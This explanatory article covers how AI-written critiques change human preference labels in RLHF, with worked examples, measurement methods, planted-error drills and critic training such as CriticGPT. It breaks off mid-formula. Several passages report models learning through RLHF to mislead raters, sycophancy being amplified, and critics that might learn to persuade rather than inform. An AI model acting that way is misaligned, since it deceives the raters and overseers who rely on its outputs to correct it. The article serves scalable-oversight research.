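# How AI-written critiques and explanations change human preference labels

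## Preference labels and why raters are given AI help

Companies that build chatbots and coding tools train the underlying language models partly on human judgments. A rater, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs, reads two responses to the same request and records which one is better. This record is called a preference label. Raters increasingly see other AI-written text alongside the responses, often a critique that points out faults in a response. The model that writes the critique is called a critic. A critique can help raters notice a fault they would have missed or lead them to a choice that the responses don't justify, and the label doesn't record which happened.

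### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to shape a model's behaviour. The online textbook RLHF Book divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they have the language model generate many responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step because asking a person to judge every response would cost too much.

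A user might ask for a Python function that returns the median of a list of temperature readings, adding that the list must stay in time order because a later step plots it. Response A is a correct three-line function with no explanation. Response B is longer and better presented, with a description at the top, comments, a worked example and a check for empty lists. But B sorts the user's own list with `readings.sort()`, which loses the time order, while A makes a sorted copy with `sorted(readings)`. B always returns the right median, so a rater who tries it on a few lists and checks only the returned number will find nothing wrong.

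Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose 100 raters compare the pair and 70 of them choose B. The formula fits their choices when $r_B - r_A = \ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. Only the difference between the scores affects the fit, so scores of 0 and 0.85 fit as well as scores of 5 and 5.85. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the fitting as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, so it learns to give higher scores for whatever features the chosen responses tend to share, such as polish if raters keep choosing polished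 code.

Training then enlarges the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealised version of the last step, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model at first writes answers like A and answers like B, which contain the bug, equally often. With $\beta = 1$ it ends up writing the B kind 70% of the time, the same as the share of raters who overlooked the bug, and with $\beta = 3$ about 93% of the time.

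Careless mistakes do far less damage than systematic ones. If 90 raters prefer A and 10 pick B because they are tired, the labels still favour A, and more labels make the estimate steadier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish occasional carelessness, which averages out with enough data, from cases where a response systematically misleads raters.

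Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for sycophancy, the systematic tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and compared the average scores. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they drew many responses and kept the top-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

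In their proof, the direction of training depends on the average of the log-odds across pairs, not on the number of pairs won. One pair in which the correction wins 99 to 1 outweighs eleven pairs in which agreement wins 60 to 40. So a critique that makes a fault plain to nearly every rater could move the scores more than many critiques that each sway a few people. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, conditions that no company meets.

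*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that people also become easier to fool. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model built from the preference labels of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but raters with three minutes per question accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. In a programming version, acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although raters had ten minutes, could run the code and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The wrong programs tended to pass the few tests that raters wrote. The experiment used preference labels only to build the question-answering reward model, and the raters judged whether answers were correct.

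### Why unaided raters miss faults

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), published with the Saunders work, explains that raters need help because people can't easily spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. It adds that models may therefore learn to write outputs that look good but contain errors people systematically overlook. Longer and more difficult outputs also take more of a rater's time, which is limited by the labelling budget.

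Raters comparing code can miss security flaws much more often than correctness errors. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had software developers choose between two pieces of code, one of them better by an objective check, so each preference label had a known right answer. Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task, and the team took the majority view of three. The majority was right on 84.9% of the correctness pairs. On security, the developers labelled 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, although an automatic analyser had found a vulnerability in one piece of code in each pair. None of them reported low confidence, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

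Liu and colleagues had also removed the comments from the code, whereas Response B in the example keeps all of its comments. They reasoned that machine-written comments can make faulty code "sound right", but they did not test this on people. When they put the comments back for their trained preference models, the models' accuracy in judging correctness fell by 6 to 10%.

Confident prose has a similar effect, and the evidence for this comes from human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Paid raters marked whether each response contained each type of error, and the researchers annotated a sample more carefully for comparison. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. A separate group scored overall quality from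 1 to 5. Those scores dropped sharply when a response refused a reasonable request, but only a little when it contained a factual error. The results suggest that raters rely on what is easy to notice. They don't measure how often raters would choose the wrong response in a pair, because both groups saw two responses at a time but judged each separately.

Raters themselves blame a lack of expertise, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to coding questions with answers people had written on the forum Stack Overflow. The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred the ChatGPT answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. Seven of the 12 attributed their mistakes to explanations that seemed logical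 and complete, and six to not knowing the topic well enough. The researchers found no significant link between topic expertise and missed errors, though a link could easily go undetected in a sample of 12. ChatGPT's error rate from 2023 is long out of date, but how the programmers responded to errors is still relevant to labelling, because all of them had tested at least some of the code.

Raters do consider correctness. Ten of the 12 programmers in Kabir's study named it as the main reason for their preferences. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) found only a weak relation between developers' preferences and their own correctness ratings, but both answers were often correct, so developers were left to choose by style.

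The problem probably grows with training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimising for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. They make this argument about AI-written research and do not measure the effect. Wen and Zhong's programming result is what we would expect if the argument also held for code.

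### Checking a criticism against finding a fault

Giving raters a critic helps only if judging the critic's output is easier than judging the response. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption and give the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". For the median function, a critic might write, "Response B calls `readings.sort()`, which reorders the user's list." The rater can confirm this within a minute by printing the list before and after running the function, instead of having to find the bug.

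One of the artificial tasks in the same work gives a simple example of how a critique can make an answer easier to check. The model has to choose true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. A rater must test every clause to confirm a solution, but if a critique names a clause that fails, the rater only needs to test that one. If the critic finds no failing clause, the rater must still test them all or trust the critic's search.

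Saunders and colleagues extend the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They treat the rater as a computer with limited time and the model as one with no limit. If people demonstrate answers, the model can learn to solve only problems that people can solve. If people judge answers, it can also learn to solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a critic helps them judge, it can also learn to solve problems where a good answer is one that no valid critique can fault. The analogy assumes that raters can recognise a valid critique, which would be hard when a critique raises a plausible false alarm about an unfamiliar library.

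Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption directly on people, using multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, participants answering alone got 66% right. Those who critiqued two earlier answers got 82.5% right, and those who judged two such critiques got 90.6%, in about the same time per question. But participants at each later stage saw more of other people's work. When the researchers used majority voting to match the total effort, the three figures became 81.8%, 86.6% and 90.6%. Most of the apparent gain from answering to critiquing came from having several attempts to compare.

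The pattern was weaker with AI-written material. On harder mathematics, participants scored 44% alone and 69% when they could see two answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Adding the model's critiques raised the score to 70%. In an English test with a smaller model, critiques helped more, raising scores from 59% to 67%.

The early evidence on preference labels was discouraging. Saunders and colleagues tried critiques on comparisons before settling on flaw-finding, where help raised detection of planted flaws in summaries from 27% to 45%. In the comparisons, raters worked faster with critiques. Human-written critiques also made a single rater agree significantly more often with the pooled choice of five unaided raters, but the gain from model-written critiques was within noise. However, agreement with unaided raters is a poor measure of whether critiques help. If all five would overlook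 `readings.sort()`, a rater who learns of it from a critique and switches to A is counted as wrong.

### Three ways a critique can change the choice

The 70 raters who chose Response B without help now read a critique saying that A is better because B reorders a list the user asked to keep in time order. Some of them change their choice. The earlier choice is the unaided label, and the later one is the assisted label. If the two differ, the change is called a flip.

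One rater did not know that `sort()` alters the original list. The rater learned this from the critique and confirmed it by running the code. The same thing would have happened if a colleague had mentioned it, or if the critique had left out which response was better.

Another rater checked nothing and accepted the critique because it sounded competent and ended with a verdict that A was better. The label is correct only by luck, since the rater would have stayed with B if the critique had claimed that A was the one that reordered the list. Anchoring, the pull of a judgment towards whatever was seen first, can have the same effect when the critique comes before the responses. In Wen and Zhong's experiment, the arguments that persuaded question-answering raters to accept wrong answers included invented statistics and selectively chosen quotations.

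A different rater had noticed `sort()` from the start but thought little of it, since changing one line would fix it and the rest of B was nicer to use. This rater learned nothing new from the critique, but it drew attention to the user's instruction, which the rater now weighs more heavily than presentation. Raters differ in how they weigh such things. Six of Kabir's programmers said that language style affected their preference; two of them liked the casual tone of human answers and four liked ChatGPT's polish. A critique can also shift the weights the other way, even if every sentence in it is true, for instance by dwelling on A's failure to handle empty lists. Here the user's instruction gives a reason to favour A, but if both functions worked, a rater couldn't tell from the code which weighting was right.

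All three influences may act on a single rater at once, and the label does not separate them because the usual dataset stores only the request, the chosen response and the rejected one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry objective used in training fits the label without capturing which qualities decided it. If enough raters flip to turn 70–30 for B into 70–30 for A, the fitted gap moves from 0.85 in B's favour to 0.85 in A's, regardless of why they flipped. Those raters may still judge the next pair differently. One who learned what `sort()` does can catch the same bug unaided, while one who followed the verdict is likely to follow the next verdict too, even when it is wrong.

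## Measuring what a critique did to the labels

Before adopting a critic, a company can run a trial to measure how critiques change its raters' labels. It randomly chooses which pairs a rater labels with the critique on screen, and obtains a trusted reference label for every pair to score the raters against. It then counts the flips towards the reference label and those away from it. Finally, it separates the pairs on which the assistant (any model whose output the rater sees, including a critic) was right from those on which it was wrong. This split is needed because average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls sharply on the pairs that the critic misjudged.

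The random assignment matters because raters who could choose when to open the critique would probably open it on the hardest pairs. The assisted labels would then look worse than the unaided ones even if the critique had helped.

### Choosing the reference labels

For the median function, a short test can supply the reference label by comparing the user's list before and after each function runs. Most pairs have no such test, so the company has to pay experts to spend longer on them. The experts should not see the critique, or it will influence the reference labels as well as the labels being checked.

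Expert labels can still favour the assistant. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge whether knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without the output of an image classifier. The classifier had been trained on the same public collection that supplied the reference labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the 50 images and found 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant on the main test. Most of the original gain had come from the ambiguous images, where the classifier steered students towards the collection's conventions. The three graders often disagreed with each other, so their grades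 may be no closer to the truth. Even so, a critic trained on a company's old preference labels could look helpful for the same reason if the reference labels came from the same guidelines.

Preference labels make especially weak reference labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses from a public preference dataset. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If a share $e$ of the reference labels is wrong at random, the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.2$, a real gain of six points is measured as 3.6. Errors that the assistant shares with the reference labels instead make it look more accurate than it is. A first trial therefore works best on pairs where one response has a demonstrable fault.

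### Counting flips in both directions

Baltay and colleagues recorded each student's answer immediately before and after the classifier's output appeared. Judged against the original labels, 184 answers changed from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. The net gain was 125 of 2,550 answers, or 4.9 percentage points, but this figure alone doesn't show how many correct answers the classifier's output made wrong.

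Some labels would change without any critique. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 preference judgments after three days, with no assistance either time. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, but only 58.6% of the time when their first preference had been slight. Comparing unaided labels with assisted labels collected days later would thus count many flips that the critique did not cause. Estimating how many requires having some raters label the same pairs twice without help. As long as raters' accuracy stays steady, chance flips from wrong to right and from right to wrong balance out, so they inflate both counts but don't change the net gain.

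Asking raters whether a critique changed their minds is a poor substitute for recording their labels before and after they read it. In 200 of Wu's trials, the page that asked participants to justify their choice secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and many defended the rejected response.

Researchers also disagree about what to call each kind of flip. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists three names for what happens when a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". Plain counts of each kind of flip are easier to compare between studies.

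### Splitting the results by whether the assistant was right

Let $p$ be the share of pairs on which the assistant's verdict, its own statement of which response is better, matches the reference label. Let $q_1$ be the raters' accuracy on those pairs and $q_0$ their accuracy on the pairs where the verdict is wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0$$

The company calculates $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately for unaided and assisted labels. For the unaided labels, it still has to run the critic on every pair, but it hides the output from the rater. If a critique contains no verdict, the company can record which response the criticisms favour.

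In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 pairs, the critic is right on 800, so $p = 0.80$. Each pair has one unaided and one assisted label.

| Critic's verdict | Unaided label | Pairs | Correct with the critique |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 580 | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 220 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **760** |

On the 800 pairs where the critic is right, the number of correct labels rises from 580 to 690, so $q_1$ rises from 72.5% to 86.25%. On the 200 pairs where the critic is wrong, it falls from 120 to 70, so $q_0$ falls from 60% to 35%. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, because 140 labels flip towards the reference label and 80 flip away from it.

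The fall in $q_0$ is over-reliance, meaning that raters did worse than they would have unaided because they followed a critic that was wrong. Counting all 130 labels that agree with a wrong verdict would overstate over-reliance, because raters would have got 70 of those pairs wrong without the critique. The 90 pairs where the critic was right but the rater stayed wrong are under-reliance.

Whether the critique helps overall depends on how often the critic is right. It adds 13.75 points to $q_1$ and takes 25 points from $q_0$, so the gain and the loss cancel when

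$$p = \frac{25}{25 + 13.75} \approx 0.645$$

Assistance makes labels less accurate when the critic is right on fewer than about 64.5% of pairs. With a critic that is right on 60%, label accuracy would fall from 67.5% to 65.75%. The calculation assumes that $q_1$ and $q_0$ stay the same as $p$ changes, which may not hold. Raters who catch a critic in many errors may start to ignore it, and the few errors of a very good critic may be the hardest to catch. Repeating the calculation for each type of task also makes sense, because a critic that is right on 80% of all pairs might be right on 95% of those involving short Python functions and only 55% of those involving legal questions.

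A critique can raise raters' average accuracy without improving the training data. Without the critique, raters make 300 errors, 80 of them on pairs the critic also gets wrong. With it, they make 240 errors, 130 of them on such pairs. Raters who see the same bad critique will tend to make the same mistake, and these shared mistakes don't average out.

Majority voting can make labels less accurate. If three raters judge independently, taking the majority raises an accuracy of 60% to about 65% but lowers one of 35% to about 28%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found this effect when students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When only a tenth of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the share missed was higher under majority voting.

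An accurate assistant can also make careless raters look good. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer unread scores 90%. They propose averaging accuracy equally over four groups, which are the four rows of the table. For the invented trial this gives 54.5%, compared with 50% for a rater who either never changed a label or always followed the critic. The 76% made the critique look far more useful than this score does.

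People can follow good advice more often without catching fewer errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of help on law-school admission questions, using a model that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw the model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, the best result on both measures. The formula gives $0.60 \times 0.892 + 0.40 \times 0.475 = 72.5\%$, which matches the study's reported accuracy. But the comparison was between kinds of help, so it doesn't show whether these participants would have caught more of the errors alone.

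### A test on eight tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) applied the split to 3,957 items from eight datasets. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters, three per item without help and three with each of two kinds of assistance, and used the most common answer in each set of three. The tasks included checking cultural facts, answering search questions, and judging whether an AI system was being deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Only one dataset, Attune, with 800 items, asked raters to choose between two AI replies, so most of the evidence concerns questions with a right answer.

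One kind of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply choosing its top answer. The other kind used Gemini 3 Flash to divide the task into smaller questions. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and raters answered the rest.

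| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's own accuracy, $p$ | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| $q_1$, unaided → assisted | 76.3% → 83.6% | 77.6% → 89.1% |
| $q_0$, unaided → assisted | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Overall, unaided → assisted | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Candidate answers barely changed raters' overall accuracy, but accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell by almost half. Shi and colleagues report the changes in $q_1$, and its levels can be calculated from their other figures. For candidate answers, the formula gives an overall accuracy of $0.653 \times 0.836 + 0.347 \times 0.206 = 61.7\%$, and it matches the other totals to within a tenth of a percentage point.

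The break-even calculation explains why the outcomes differed. Candidate answers added 7.3 points to $q_1$ and took 16.1 from $q_0$, so the model had to be right about 69% of the time to break even, and Sonnet was right less often than that. The smaller questions required only about 56% accuracy, which Gemini exceeded. This doesn't prove that dividing the task is the better method, because the researchers could not afford to test both methods with both models.

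Unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all 3,957 items, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 78.0% accuracy. With candidate answers on screen, that share falls to about 7%. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had earlier split their results the same way. Shi's team also tried many automatic rules for choosing between the rater's answer and the model's, but on average these did slightly worse than the better of the two alone.

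The effects differed greatly by task. Both kinds of assistance improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on the search questions and by 6.2 points on one of the deception tasks. When a detailed plan for the household robot was unsafe, unaided raters judged it correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given smaller questions. Both kinds of assistance made raters better at approving safe plans, but a company that cared mainly about dangerous ones might reject it.

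The results on the preference task are largely inconclusive. On the 412 Attune pairs held back for testing, raters agreed with the reference labels 46.1% of the time without help, 50.2% with candidate answers and 44.7% with smaller questions, each plus or minus about five points. The reference labels recorded what the person in the original conversation had preferred, but the raters did not see the earlier part of that conversation.

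In one Attune item, a user had asked whether any studies found that music has bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, and one ended with a question about whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The original user preferred that reply, and so did all three unaided raters. Sonnet's rationale included the objection that the movie question seemed out of place without prior context, and all three raters who read the rationale chose the other reply. The scoring counts these three raters as wrong because their choice differed from the original user's, although they may have reasoned well from the text they saw.

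Shi and colleagues call their comparisons between conditions observational. They ran each condition as a separate study, and nobody rated the same dataset under more than one condition. It is not clear from their records that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences could come from who took part.

They also judged whether a model was right by the answers it gave on its own, not by the advice raters saw. On the search questions and the cultural facts, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted, so an item could count as one the model got right even though the rater had read wrong advice. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% shows that assisted raters shared more of Sonnet's errors, but it does not measure exactly how they responded to bad advice. A company can avoid this problem by scoring the critique that raters saw.

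During the analysis, the team caught two mistakes that could easily happen elsewhere. Leftover data from an earlier collection gave the unaided condition about seven raters per search question, while the assisted conditions had three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful where it was not. On the cultural questions, the parsing software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none from the smaller-questions condition, where the interface controlled what people could type. This difference in discarded answers accounted for most of the smaller-questions method's apparent advantage on the task.

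### The same raters or different ones

Using separate groups of raters for the aided and unaided labels, as Shi's study did, prevents what people learn from the assistant from affecting the unaided labels. But one group may be more skilled than the other, so the trial needs random assignment and a good number of raters. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) timed developers on a programming task and used separate groups because nobody could do the same task twice without learning from the first attempt.

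If the same raters work with and without help, differences in their skill cancel out. Zhu's team had 19 students judge whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification, in mixed order, and never saw the same problem twice. Accuracy was 83.6% without justifications and 80.9% with them. Half of the answers were wrong by design, so the result is weak evidence about a model that is usually right.

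Giving the same rater both aided and unaided pairs is riskier when the aid is a critique, because a rater who has learned about `sort()` from one critique applies that knowledge to later unaided pairs. This improves the unaided labels and makes the critique's effect look smaller than it was.

Counting how often a critique changes a rater's label requires two labels from that rater for the same pair. The unaided label has to come first because the rater can't forget the critique after reading it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. This is quick and leaves little time for the person's opinion to change for other reasons. However, answering first may change how a rater reads the critique, so the result applies only to labelling tasks that also ask for an answer first.

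Baltay's study combined both approaches. About half of the students began with the classifier and half without it, and after 28 days they labeled the same images the other way. Their first answers in the assisted session were 60.4% accurate, the same as their answers in the unaided session, so the extra steps had not changed how well they judged alone. The drawback of the long gap was that 17 of the 68 students who enrolled missed the second session.

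A company that labels pairs every day can reasonably use separate groups for the main comparison and collect labels before and after the critique on a smaller sample. The main comparison then matches normal work, and the sample shows which labels changed after the critique.

### Testing raters with deliberately wrong critiques

$q_0$ is harder to measure when the critic is better. If the critic is right on 95% of pairs, a trial with 1,000 pairs contains only 50 wrong verdicts, and an estimate of 35% for $q_0$ has a margin of error of about 13 points. A company can get more wrong verdicts by writing wrong critiques on purpose.

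In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a routine check in which an organisation secretly introduces mistakes into an assistant's output and observes whether people reject them. The organisation can add the mistakes by hand or instruct the model to mislead. The mistakes must matter without being obvious, and the researchers suggest varying their severity when nobody knows in advance which ones a person should catch. They do not test the proposal.

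For the median function, a planted critique might falsely claim that `sorted(readings)` in Response A changes the user's list. A rater can disprove this by printing the list. Another critique might correctly state that A fails on an empty list but wrongly conclude that B is better, even though B breaks the user's instruction. Raters who check every factual claim would catch the first error but could still accept the second, so a company needs to test raters on both.

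Planted errors can have a large effect even on specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These are values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ with assistance, and measuring over-reliance would also require the radiologists' accuracy on the same mammograms without it.

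Absurd errors are a narrower test than plausible ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip and offered AI suggestions, ten of which were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. It counted how many impossible suggestions people copied into their answers. Someone who copies one has probably not thought about it, but someone who rejects it could still believe a plausible false claim about a programming library.

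The result also depends on which pairs the company chooses for planted errors. In Shi's study, unaided raters were right on 76.3% of the items that Sonnet got right but on only 36.7% of those it got wrong, so the model's natural errors fell mostly on items that people also found hard. Wrong critiques planted on randomly chosen pairs would fall mostly on easier ones and could make raters look more vigilant than they are. Comparing how raters handle the planted errors and any natural errors in the trial would give some idea of the difference.

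The number of planted errors is a compromise between keeping raters as alert as they normally are and estimating $q_0$ precisely. In a field experiment by Epping's team, a fifth of the unlabelled blood cells were cancerous. Labellers missed fewer of them when half of the practice cells with feedback were cancerous, instead of a fifth. If critiques work similarly, raters who see many wrong ones, and learn that they were wrong, will become more alert than they would be in ordinary work. Planting very few errors would leave the estimate of $q_0$ as uncertain as before.

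The trial also needs correct critiques on comparable pairs, because a rater who rejects every critique would pass a test made up only of wrong ones. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become too distrustful after a drill, and recommend explaining its purpose afterwards. Labels from pairs with planted errors have to stay out of the training data, because the company misled the raters who gave them.

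## Training a critic and checking that it finds real flaws

To get a critic for such a trial, a company can prompt a general chatbot to criticise each response or train a model for the job. Either way, it has to measure how many of the faults the critiques report are real and how many real faults they miss, because a rater with a few minutes per pair can't check everything.

### Learning from human-written critiques

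Saunders and colleagues trained an early critic in 2022 by having it imitate people. Their raters wrote short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They also criticised summaries written by the model, judged whether model-written critiques were helpful, and rewrote summaries to remove the faults. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The team trained a single model on all these tasks, so it could use what it learned from writing summaries to criticise them.

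In the main experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed and the rest sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. These raters could adopt a critique with one click. They found about 50% more faults than raters working alone, in roughly the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have been accepting whatever critiques they were shown.

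The deliberately misleading summaries provided a check on this, because their writers knew which flaw they had hidden. Raters found that flaw more often with critiques. The writers also judged every other fault that raters reported. They considered 73% of the faults valid when raters worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. With critiques, the number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The extra faults were therefore about as likely to be valid as the ones raters found by themselves, though most were minor.

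Raters in this experiment looked for flaws in single summaries rather than choosing between two. They also scored each summary from 1 to 7, and critiques lowered the average score of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9. There were no reference scores, so the lower scores may or may not have been more accurate. In a comparison of two responses, critiques would change the preference label only if they lowered one response's score more than the other's.

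Saunders's team also found that a model can often detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. They had the model write two answers and compared two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used a critique of each answer, and people rated how severe the criticism was. On summaries, the yes-or-no judgments led to better choices, and their advantage did not shrink in larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques led to better choices, possibly because a program with the right answers checked the critiques.

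In a related test, the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones without human help. Its critiques identified the misleading summary less reliably than its yes-or-no judgment did, even when the researchers generated many critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. The researchers suspected that the score favoured nitpicks over severe faults. A critic with this weakness could give a rater several accurate complaints but leave out the fault that should decide the comparison.

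### Training on planted bugs

CriticGPT, a code critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model, learned from people's rankings of critiques rather than by imitation. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. First, a contractor edited a coding answer written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. Changing `sorted(readings)` to `readings.sort()` in the median function would be such a bug. The contractor was also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

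The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better, but they agreed much more when they had a planted bug to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

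The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make the critic write critiques that scored highly. The preference labels at this stage compared critiques, not responses to users. A critic trained this way could learn to persuade raters as well as inform them. Planting bugs limits this risk only for those bugs.

A search procedure then controlled how long the critiques were. The program forced the critic to quote a passage of code and comment on it, sampled four continuations, and kept the two with the best reward-model scores. After four rounds it had 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

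$$\texttt{rm\_score} + \texttt{LENGTH\_MODIFIER} \times \text{number of highlights}$$

where a highlight is a quoted passage with a comment. Suppose one candidate has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The company can therefore change how much the critic reports without retraining it.

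On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors also preferred CriticGPT to ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it wrote fewer nitpicks and invented fewer problems.

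The bugs that people plant for training differ from the ones that models write. The version of CriticGPT without the search learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic's score on planted bugs can therefore overstate how well it will do on the responses that raters see.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

A critic that writes more comments is more likely to catch the bug that matters, but also more likely to invent a problem. Suppose each comment independently has a 25% chance of naming the bug that matters and a 20% chance of describing a problem that doesn't exist. Two comments catch the bug 44% of the time and include an invented problem 36% of the time. Five comments catch it 76% of the time and include an invented problem 67% of the time. Real comments aren't independent, but McAleese and colleagues found throughout their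 project that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

This trade-off is between precision, the share of a critic's comments that are correct, and recall, the share of real faults that it names. Training and search can improve both, but once the critic is fixed, raising one mostly means lowering the other. McAleese's team did not know which balance would produce the best labels, because testing this would have required collecting labels and training a separate model for every setting, which was too expensive.

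A later formula gives a way to think about the choice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, a reviewer for programmers' code changes. They want each comment to have a positive expected value. If $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves when correct, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, the comment is worth showing when

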